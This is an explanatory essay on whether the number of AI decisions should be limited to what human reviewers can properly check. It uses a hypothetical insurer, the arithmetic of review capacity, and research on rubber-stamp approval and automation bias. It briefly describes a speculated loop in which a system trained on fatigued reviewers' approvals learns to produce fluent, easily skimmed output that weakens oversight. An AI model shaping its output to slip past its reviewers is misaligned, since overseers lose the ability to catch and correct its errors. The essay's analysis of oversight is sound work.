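# Should the volume of AI decisions be capped by human review capacity?

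## Volume, review capacity and the kinds of human review

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks what an automated system has decided, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, grant a loan, shortlist a job applicant or merge a software change. Regulators rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address their faults. But Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such mandates specify what reviewers must do without specifying how review capacity should keep up with the number of decisions.

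When human review capacity falls far short of the number of AI decisions, some people conclude that human review should be dropped. Others would cap the number of decisions a system makes at what people can adequately review or audit. Judging between these positions requires a rough idea of how much review a given number of decisions needs, and what kind.

### The capacity condition

Volume, N, is the number of decisions an AI system makes in a period, say a month. Review time, t, is the time a reviewer needs to check one decision properly. Review capacity, C, is the hours of careful checking that reviewers can supply in the same period, and coverage is the share of decisions that a person checks. People can check every decision only if

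N × t ≤ C

If the left side is larger, coverage cannot exceed C / (N × t). Naito states the same inequality with different symbols and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. That description seems too cautious, since the inequality is nearly arithmetic and the uncertainty is in which numbers to put in.

A hypothetical insurer uses AI to decide 1,000,000 claims a month and employs 20 reviewers. After leave, training and meetings, each reviewer has 120 hours a month for checking claims, so the team has 2,400 hours. A proper check takes 6 minutes, so the team can check 24,000 claims a month, or 2.4% of the total. Checking every claim would take 100,000 hours a month and require about 833 reviewers.

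The six-minute figure calls for some caution because it is an average over one mix of claims and will change if the mix does. Review time depends on how deep a check the insurer wants, and it varies a great deal from case to case. Naito compares a patent application that has three claims and ten pages with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Counting each as one application hides most of the difference in work. Naito also splits review time into triage (working out what kind of statement it is and so which standard applies), judgment of the content, and response (whatever has to happen afterwards). Response could take the insurer more time than it first appears, because a claim that the reviewer finds to be wrong needs a correction and probably a letter. A month with many errors therefore takes longer to review than a month with few.

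Review capacity requires access to the original material as well as time. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), an analysis of software teams that approve code written by AI agents, defines capacity as the ability to reconstruct, in the time available, what went into a decision, how the result came about and how it could fail. A reviewer who sees the AI's summary of a claim but not the invoice behind it may have plenty of time and still be unable to check the claim.

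### What each kind of review protects

A coverage of 2.4% might be nearly worthless or quite sufficient, depending on which claims the reviewers look at and when.

In prior review, a person checks a decision before it takes effect, which protects that individual decision. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort the roles people play around AI systems by their causal effect. They describe a required approval as a gate, because no decision comes out without the person's contribution. The length of the wait does not matter. If the insurer held all its payments until Friday and a reviewer went through the batch before they were released, that would still be prior review. Prior review takes N × t hours, so twice the claims would require twice the reviewers.

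In a sampling audit, people check a random sample of decisions already made to estimate how often the system errs. This protects average quality. In Baum and Laux's scheme, a periodic audit corrects the system's future behaviour after the audited decisions have gone out. An insurer can still correct the wrongly decided claims in its sample, but a claimant whose wrongful denial fell outside the sample gets no benefit, except perhaps a better system next time.

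In return, the audit's cost hardly grows with volume. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many cases are in the sample, and very little on what share of the total they make up. A random sample of 1,000 claims takes the insurer 100 hours to check, and it measures the error rate about as well for ten million claims as for one million. (This holds when the insurer wants to limit the share of wrong decisions. If it wants to limit their number, the audit has to grow too.)

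In an appeal, a person re-examines a decision because someone affected by it asks. Appeals protect those who complain, and few do. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that insurers selling through the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19% of those they received. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, roughly 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials they re-examined, so about a third of appeals succeeded.

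People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that a third of all the other denials were wrong as well. There is even less reason to assume that people who didn't appeal were satisfied. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Hardly anyone appeals when an insurer wrongly pays a claim, so appeals give a lopsided picture of a system's errors even where customers know their rights.

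Appeals work does grow in proportion to volume, but from a small base. If the invented insurer denied 19% of its claims and its customers appealed as rarely as those in KFF's data, it would face about 590 appeals a month. If each appeal took an hour, which is a guess, they would take up a quarter of the team's capacity.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses older terms that divide the subject slightly differently. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in at exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Monitoring is useful, but at high volume it has little to do with checking decisions. The insurer's AI settles a claim every 2.6 seconds, day and night, so the person monitoring it watches alarms and charts.

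Darapaneni and colleagues think effective designs combine these roles according to the stakes, because reviewers who approve each decision end up rubber-stamping when throughput is high, and those who review decisions in aggregate notice harm to individuals late.

### Nominal review

If the insurer still requires a person to approve every claim and keeps the team at 20, each reviewer will now have 50,000 claims a month to approve, which leaves 8.6 seconds for each. Almost none of the claims will be checked, even though each will have a reviewer's name and a time of approval on record.

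Nominal review is approval by a person who has not had the time, information or attention to check. Romanchuk and Bondar call it ritual review, in which "the signature persists; the understanding does not." It results from asking for more approvals than the capacity condition allows, even when everyone is diligent and follows procedure.

It is less clear how suddenly review deteriorates as workload grows. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some threshold, checking stops working as a basis for decisions at all, and they say their argument needs no empirical calibration. Naito cites evidence that suggests a more gradual decline, at least over the range of workloads studied. When patent examiners win promotions that reduce the hours allotted to each application, they search less, grant more, and grant patents of lower average validity. This evidence doesn't make the insurer's review adequate,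 because its reviewers would be working at about forty times the proper pace.

Nominal review also makes the insurer underestimate its system's error rate. Naito calculates the number of missed errors as volume times error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss, while the institution sees and reacts to only the errors they catch. Suppose 1% of the insurer's claim decisions are wrong, or 10,000 a month, and reviewers spending 8.6 seconds on each claim notice one error in twenty. The log then records 500 errors, an apparent rate of 0.05%. The other 9,500 go out with human approval, and a manager who reads the log has good reason to raise the volume further.

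Approval records do not show how much of the review a person did. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, examined 360 approvals of software changes by someone other than the change's author. Of these, 259 came from engineers' accounts, at a median of 6.5 per reviewer per working day. AI agents had done part of the reading behind those approvals. One engineer described letting an agent review an agent's work and then re-validating its findings, which checks what the agent found but not what it missed. The platform recorded only the approval, not how the engineer had reached it. The volume was manageable, so this gap in the record does not depend on reviewers being overloaded.

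*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models build and test, proposes a better measurement, which compares the median review time with the time available for each decision. It also concludes that an operator is not reviewing if they never override a machine whose measured error rate is above zero. This second test misses reviewers who override occasionally but approve most decisions without properly checking them. Where a competent reviewer would need more time than is available, the paper recommends taking the action out of the approval queue and letting the machine act within fixed bounds, which is at least honest about the lack of proper review.

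UK law is moving the same way. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, counts a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and significant decisions of that kind require special safeguards. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, the human must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. An insurer would not escape the rules on automated decisions just by adding a signature to each claim.

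The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey of organisations that use AI in which 84% reported checking automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The organisations were describing their own practices, and not all of them use AI for decisions about people. In recruitment, however, SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the regulator found many employers using automated recruitment were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions. The two findings cover different groups, so they do not contradict each other, but together they are a reason to distrust an unsupported statement that a human checks the output.

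A nominal approval does not shift responsibility to the reviewer either. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender's employee who reviews about 300 AI proposals a day, including some to freeze accounts. With six usable hours, the employee has 72 seconds for each proposal. In their view, the lender is still responsible for the frozen accounts, and the employee's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between the lender and the employee.

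### Three policies

The insurer has three policies open to it that do not rest on pretending.

The insurer can drop human review, let the AI decide all one million claims, and rely on testing before launch and automatic monitoring afterwards. Reviewer capacity then no longer limits volume. A rule that requires human approval but gives reviewers only 8.6 seconds per claim belongs in this category too, even if the insurer calls it human review.

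The insurer can review every decision and limit volume to what its reviewers can handle. With 20 reviewers, that means 24,000 AI decisions a month. Naito (2026) argues for this kind of limit in *The Supervision Paradox*, which predates *Flow-by-Flow*. Naito proposes hard caps on daily case loads, a ban on approving cases in batches, and approval screens designed to slow reviewers down. Naito expects the autonomous use of AI to shrink as the technology improves, because output will outgrow what people can supervise. The argument covers only fields where errors have very serious consequences and no formal or statistical test can establish correctness, which probably excludes a good part of an insurer's routine work.

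Capping AI decisions does not always reduce the work to be done, a further difficulty that *Flow-by-Flow* mostly avoids through its choice of examples. AI helps to multiply submissions to patent offices and journals, so limiting intake removes some of the work. But the insurer's claims come from burst pipes and broken legs. If the insurer's AI may decide only 24,000 of them, people must decide the other 976,000 by hand or let the claimants wait.

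The insurer can instead limit volume to what its audits, mandatory reviews and appeals can handle. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar limit, a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, set by risk tier and period. Low-risk, reversible actions can go through automatically, while high-impact or irreversible ones still need a person. When the load exceeds the limit, the operator must slow the system, pause its less important work or add reviewers.

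Under this policy, only the hours for mandatory prior review, the audit and appeals must together fit within C, and most decisions require no review time. On the rough figures above, the insurer uses 100 hours for its audit and 590 for appeals, which leaves 1,710 hours, enough to check 17,100 claims before they take effect. It could keep deciding a million claims a month if no more than 1.7% of them needed human review first.

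## The argument that volume makes human review impossible

With 20 reviewers and a million claims a month, the insurer will leave at least 97.6% of its AI's decisions unchecked, whatever its policy. That shows only that people can't check every decision. To conclude that the insurer should drop human review, one needs a further premise, and people who draw the conclusion rely on four different ones:

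- People cannot check so many decisions, and a rule that demands the impossible is pointless (the capacity version).
- People who approve similar decisions all day soon stop paying attention, so their approval protects nobody (the fatigue version).
- The AI is wrong less often than people are, so people who intervene will mostly make its decisions worse (the accuracy version).
- Review holds up every decision to catch a few errors, and the delay costs more than the errors would (the delay version).

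### Who holds which version

Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that human reviewers can't keep up with AI. A single fraud model may assess millions of transactions an hour, and an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps on its own, can produce a record too long and dense for anyone to interpret. Kazim concludes that AI should monitor AI, while people set the rules, decide when a system must stop and answer for the results. The article also advises executives to invest in governance tools, which Kazim's company sells.

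Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, supports the fatigue version of the argument. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he told The Register in June 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compares them to emergency nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency.

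Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end" in place of approvals. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible. Amazon also limits agents with fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task.

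This design is reasonable when someone can say in advance what an agent must never do, such as delete a live database. It would help the insurer less, because denying a claim is sometimes right, and somebody has to read the invoice and the policy document to tell. A claimant who knows who deployed the system knows whom to blame, but somebody still has to find the error.

The Next Web presents Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing with Amazon, though their positions differ. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, described a move in cyber defence towards AI-led work that humans oversee. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would rather build a company's accumulated judgment into its AI systems than put a human checkpoint at every step. IBM wants human accountability at all stages of AI development and calls the human in the loop "liability laundering". All three object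 to having people approve each action, but none proposes removing people altogether.

Google has also become warier of the phrase "humans in the loop". In a note quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026), the news site 404 Media says Google asked it to replace a published statement with one that no longer called keeping humans in the loop critical. This change of wording is weak evidence about what the company does.

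Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the accuracy version the "Awful Human Argument" and criticise it. They cite as proponents Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor, who write that machine-learning predictions often outperform people at important tasks, and Cass Sunstein, who argues that algorithms can eliminate "noise", the unwanted variability in human judgments. Both claims are about who should make a decision in the first place. Even if an AI errs less than people overall, a reviewer could still improve its decisions by catching its mistakes. But Solove and Matsumi also report studies in which people overlooked algorithms' errors and made results less accurate by departing from the algorithms' output. These findings give some support to leaving people out.

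*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, presents a mild form of the delay version. It argues that effective oversight of agents, even where possible, can be expensive and can undermine their main attraction, which is that they work on their own.

The AI company Anthropic describes the same pressure in its own software development. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because its model Claude now writes it, though Anthropic says this figure overstates the true productivity gain. If people can't review code as fast as Claude generates it, the company writes, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development." It later says that code review has already become a bottleneck. Anthropic's product announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* adds that reviewers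 skim many changes instead of reading them closely, and that only 16% of changes at the company used to receive substantive review comments, though some of the rest presumably needed none.

Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a software change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the change takes three hours instead of ten. Even if writing took no time, review would still take two hours, so the whole process would be at most five times as fast.

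A manager can use this to find the slow step, but it doesn't follow that they should remove it, and Anthropic doesn't say they should. In the same essay, the company writes that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, though it worries that a slowdown could let less cautious developers catch up. So by Anthropic's own account, a bottleneck in AI development isn't obviously bad.

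### From "not every decision" to "no decision"

The capacity version has a gap, because even if the insurer's reviewers cannot check a million claims, it doesn't follow that they should check none. They have ample capacity for the 100-hour sampling audit, which would still let the insurer estimate how often its AI is wrong.

Kazim anticipates the proposal to use sampled audits. According to the SiliconANGLE article, no serious technology leader thinks they are real oversight of systems that change thousands of times a second. This objection has some force when a system keeps learning while it runs, because the system may have changed since last week's sample was taken. It has much less force for a claims model that changes only when the insurer installs a new version. Kazim's stronger argument is that human review cannot stop a failure that unfolds at machine speed, such as a flash crash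 in a financial market. The operator needs an automatic stop for such failures. But an insurer that needs an automatic stop can still use an audit, because the two deal with different failures.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, start from the same premise as Kazim and propose a demanding form of human oversight. They find that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while human reviewers comment less per line, and they think volume may overwhelm oversight long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors select some important research work and question the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If those people fail, they would have to stop developing the work, and hold back any release that depends on it, until they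 have corrected the failure. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

Auditors would examine only a few pieces of work, but everyone would have a reason to understand their own because any piece might be chosen. This is still a proposal, and the auditors' results wouldn't give an unbiased error rate because they choose important work. The proposal shows that a check on a small share of output can be used to stop the rest.

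Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies social media moderation, accepts that individual review fails at high volume. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that treating moderation as millions of small court cases, each with a right of appeal, produces "accountability theatre", and that regulators should look instead at the decisions made before any post comes up for review. In an interview by Hendrix (2022) in *The Sunday Show*, she said that Facebook had made about 300,000 takedown decisions since they had started talking, and that a platform can never get all of those right. A platform can choose which way to err, as Facebook did early in the pandemic when it enforced a ban on mask advertisements strictly enough to catch volunteer mask makers. Looser enforcement would have let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021)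 frames the question as which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer.

The insurer makes comparable choices when it decides how sure the AI must be before denying a claim, or which documents a claimant must supply. It may make a few dozen such decisions a year, each affecting hundreds of thousands of claims, so people have ample time to review them properly.

Douek also gives an example of how lopsided appeals can be. Facebook's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation, received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's removed. She points out that there is no reason to think Facebook is 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up.

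Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that Douek presents a false choice between reviewing individual decisions and overseeing the system. Klonick argues that individual decisions are part of the system, so understanding it requires examining them, and that setting the two against each other endangers procedural protections for users that scholars and advocates worked hard to win. The first point, at least, seems right. To learn the insurer's error rate, somebody has to check whether individual claims were decided correctly. A claimant wrongly denied an operation also needs someone to look at that claim, however well the insurer chose its settings.

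### Who sets the volume

The capacity version also treats N as given. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies social media platforms, questions this in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020). He notes that supporters of automated moderation often justify it as a necessary response to the enormous size of platforms like Facebook and YouTube. But even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, he writes, "it is not clear that we should."

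Platforms reached that size partly by choice. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) links their size to a business strategy of acquiring users quickly and putting growth ahead of quality, and participants in the study described chronic underinvestment in safety teams. A platform that chooses to grow beyond its review capacity hasn't shown that human review is impossible.

Once volume is a choice, the same arithmetic supports a different conclusion:

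1. Decisions of this kind need human review.
2. People cannot review N of them.
3. So the system should not make N of them.

The capacity condition doesn't determine whether to cap volume or drop review. That choice depends on whether someone is more confident that the decisions need review or that the system should run at its present volume.

Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that human review will always be limited to human scale, so automated decisions should not be used in high-risk settings until the systems can deliberate with people on human terms. Clyde adds that if there were enough workers to review every decision faithfully, they could make the decisions themselves and nobody would need the automation.

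That last step doesn't hold if checking a decision takes less time than making it. If an insurance clerk takes 20 minutes to decide a claim and a reviewer takes 6 to check one, an insurer with a million claims a month needs about 2,800 clerks to decide them but only 833 reviewers to check them. But Clyde means a demanding kind of review, in which reviewers could justify each decision as their own, and that might well take closer to 20 minutes.

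The best argument against cutting volume is that other people bear the consequences. If the insurer's AI may decide only 24,000 claims a month and nobody takes over the rest, the backlog grows by 976,000 claims every month and reaches 11.7 million after a year. A correct payment that arrives a year late harms the claimant, as a wrongful denial does. To decide the extra 976,000 claims a month by hand, at 20 minutes each, the insurer would need about 2,700 more staff. It might not find them, and their wages would be passed on in premiums.

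This reply is strong for claims, where the need exists whether or not there is an AI to meet it. It is weaker where the operator creates the volume. A company whose AI sends unsolicited offers or writes optional software features can do less of this without making anyone wait. Even the largest platforms have some control over how fast posts spread. Douek describes Facebook slowing the spread of posts and enforcing its rules more strictly before certain elections, though the platforms say such measures lead to more wrongful removals.

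### The price of waiting

People who make the delay argument compare the cost of holding up every decision with the cost of the errors that review would catch. For a single decision, prior review is worth having if

p × s × L > r + d

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, s is the detection rate (the share of real errors that a reviewer notices), L is the loss avoided by catching the error in time, r is the cost of the reviewer's time and d is the cost of the delay. Suppose 1% of the insurer's decisions are wrong, reviewers notice 80% of errors, and six minutes of a reviewer's time cost $4. On a $150 claim, review prevents an expected loss of $1.20, so it isn't worth $4 even if the delay costs nothing. On a $30,000 operation it prevents an expected loss of $240, and the insurer should review the decision unless the delay costs more than $236.

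A delay might do far more harm when an operation is urgent. Even then, the insurer could let approvals through at once and hold only the denials for a reviewer. So the delay argument applies to a great many small claims but applies little to the large ones. It doesn't apply to a sampling audit, which delays nothing.

Some facts that people cite to show that oversight is difficult are also reasons to wait for human review. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that shutting down an agent or rolling back its work may be ineffective, and may be impossible when its actions are consequential and irreversible. Checking a decision beforehand is more valuable when nobody can undo a mistake.

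### Tired reviewers

Brandwine says people handle approval requests well at first but get worse as the requests keep coming. That is at least as good a reason to send them fewer requests as it is to stop asking for their approval.

Fewer requests would not entirely solve the problem, though. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing automated systems weakens the abilities it depends on, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer." A person who rarely has to intervene loses track of what the system is doing, gets less practice at the underlying work, and comes to accept whatever the system proposes. This can happen even when the workload is manageable. If one of the insurer's reviewers checks 1,200 claims a month at the proper pace and 1% are wrong, they will see about a dozen errors, or one every couple of working days, with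 a long run of correct decisions in between.

The decline could also reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads fluently. A system trained on those approvals might learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less careful. They infer this possibility from how developers train these systems and don't claim to have observed the whole loop.

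The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite varies in relevance. Decades of research on automation have documented how operators lose skill and awareness, and this applies well to people reviewing AI decisions. The studies of language models are newer, and one that found reduced brain connectivity measured people writing essays, which is a rather different task from checking decisions. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way.

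They would keep oversight, and they recommend breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, regular periods of work without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. They would also plant known errors among the ordinary cases and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training. They favour reviewing related actions together as a batch, so that a reviewer examines one complete piece of work as a whole. This differs from the practice Naito wants to ban, which is approving many separate cases at once.

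These measures take time away from review. If the insurer's reviewers spent one day in five deciding claims without the AI, its review capacity would fall from 2,400 hours to 1,920, enough to check 19,200 claims instead of 24,000. Accounting for the evidence on fatigue therefore lowers the number of decisions people can review, but not to zero.

### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

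The number of wrong decisions is the volume multiplied by the error rate, so it rises whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Suppose the insurer's staff used to decide 100,000 claims a month and got 3% wrong, making 3,000 errors. Its AI decides a million claims a month and gets 1% wrong, making 10,000 errors, more than three times as many even though its error rate is a third of the staff's.

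At a large enough volume, even a tiny error rate produces errors regularly. Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, quotes the observation that at Twitter's size a one-in-a-million event happens 500 times a day. Software may be approaching a similar problem. Anthropic reports that the code-hosting platform GitHub received about a billion code commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on pace for roughly 14 billion in 2026. Unless the rate of serious mistakes per commit fell by a factor of about 14, the total number of serious mistakes would rise.

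Whether the insurer's extra 7,000 errors count against the AI depends on where the other 900,000 claims came from. If rival insurers used to decide them by hand and also got 3% wrong, the insurers together made 30,000 errors, and the AI has cut that total by two thirds. In that case, a fair comparison with people has to include the rivals' past errors as well as the insurer's own. If the claims are new, because cheap processing let the insurer sell policies it would not otherwise have offered, the errors are new too, and the insurer has to weigh them against the value of the extra cover.

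The distribution of errors matters as well as their number. Solove and Matsumi argue that AI makes bias worse by applying it at a scale and with a consistency that people cannot match. A clerk who decides 360 claims a month and dislikes one kind of claimant can harm at most 360 of them a month, and other clerks may not share the prejudice. A fault in the insurer's AI affects every claimant of that kind. Variation between clerks keeps any single prejudice from deciding every case, though Sunstein counts that variation as a defect, and it certainly is one for a claimant who gets a harsh clerk.

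Solove and Matsumi also doubt that "accurate" always has a clear meaning. There can be a correct answer to whether a defendant is guilty, but the right length of a sentence depends on what one thinks punishment is for. Most insurance claims are more like the question of guilt, since the policy either covers the damage or doesn't. For a discretionary payment, an error rate would partly measure agreement with whoever decided which answers were correct.

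Defenders of automation can fairly reply that no insurer ever had a second person check every decision its clerks made, so it is odd to demand that of a machine that makes fewer mistakes. That seems right as an argument against universal review, but it doesn't justify dropping review altogether, because competent insurers checked samples of their clerks' work and looked harder at the large claims.

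The accuracy version of the argument also depends on an error rate that usually comes from human review. In some fields, people can judge decisions by their outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. But a wrongly denied insurance claim usually looks like any other denial until a person reads the file. If an insurer stopped checking in January because its AI was wrong only 1% of the time, by June it would have little way of knowing whether that was still true, apart from appeals by the few claimants who complain.

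## Measuring how much reviewers can check and how much they miss

An insurer that relies on people to find its AI's errors needs to know how many claims they can check properly and how many errors they miss in the claims they check. It can measure both, though measuring missed errors takes more effort.

### From headcount to hours

The insurer pays each reviewer for about 160 hours a month. Leave and sickness take 16 of these, breaks 10, training 8 and meetings 6. That leaves 120 hours for checking claims, or 2,400 for the team of 20.

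To measure review time, the insurer can give reviewers the complete files for a random sample of claims and let them take as long as they need. A second reviewer should check the same claims independently, since the time taken by a careless check is useless for planning. Suppose nine claims in ten take 4 minutes and the tenth takes 18. The median is 4 minutes, but the insurer should plan with the mean of 5.4 because long cases use up hours too. A manager who planned on 4 minutes would expect the team to check 36,000 claims a month.

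When a reviewer thinks the AI is wrong, a second person has to settle the matter. If that takes 20 minutes and happens on 3% of claims, it adds 0.6 minutes to the average review time, bringing it to six minutes and the team's capacity to 24,000 claims. If the AI got worse and reviewers disputed 10% of its decisions, the average would rise to 7.4 minutes and the team could check only about 19,500 claims.

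Few studies publish review times for AI output. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. In another study it covers, the software took about one minute to draft the note for a 15-minute appointment.

How much of a system's work people must review also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's answers but 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second gave better signs of which answers were doubtful.

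### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own knowledge or the evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

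If the bad advice did no harm on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But these physicians were using advice to make a diagnosis, whereas the insurer's reviewers start from a finished decision, which may be even easier to accept.

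Supporting evidence can make an AI's wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, those who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to believe the AI may have been readier to see support in its sources. Still, an insurer whose AI quotes a policy clause beside each denial should test whether reviewers notice when the clause doesn't apply.

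People may also do badly on the cases that most need human judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a procedure had passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its outputs adopted the wrong answer more than half the time.

Warnings help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, half of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

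Reviewers also lose attention over time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the research back to Mackworth's 1948 studies, in which people watching for brief signals detected fewer of them the longer they watched. According to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, the decline was substantial within the first 30 minutes.

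A recent experiment links mind wandering to overlooking rare faults. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some participants and on 50% for the others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. Participants were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group.

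Reviewers can miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Taking the majority vote of seven students increased the misses, because the typical student was more often wrong than right about a cancerous cell. An insurer that gives a claim to several reviewers should therefore investigate even a single objection rather than wait for a majority.

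Only 1% of the insurer's claims are wrong, so its reviewers face errors as rare as the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment. However, checking an invoice against a policy is quite different from glancing at a cell, and a fixed procedure may partly protect reviewers from missing rare errors. When errors are common, review can work very well. *For the record* cites evidence that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

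### Less time per case

Some of the best evidence on hurried review comes from the US patent office, where examiners get fewer hours per application as they are promoted. An application gets about 19 hours on average, and an examiner at the top grade has roughly half as long as one at the bottom. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that examiners with less time search less and grant weaker patents, which is the finding Naito cites. They followed the same examiners through their promotions, so the result can't simply reflect the office promoting lenient people. But a promotion also brings experience and standing, so it isn't quite the same as cutting someone's hours at random.

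A smaller study of pathologists suggests that time pressure can do harm without changing how often people accept wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, with or without time pressure. However, their final estimates were less accurate under pressure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one interview participant gave an example of hurried oversight, describing how they asked an AI agent to write software, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code.

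The best-known case of very fast review is the insurer Cigna's PxDx system, described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 30,000 hours. The doctors signed in batches, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent looking at a file.

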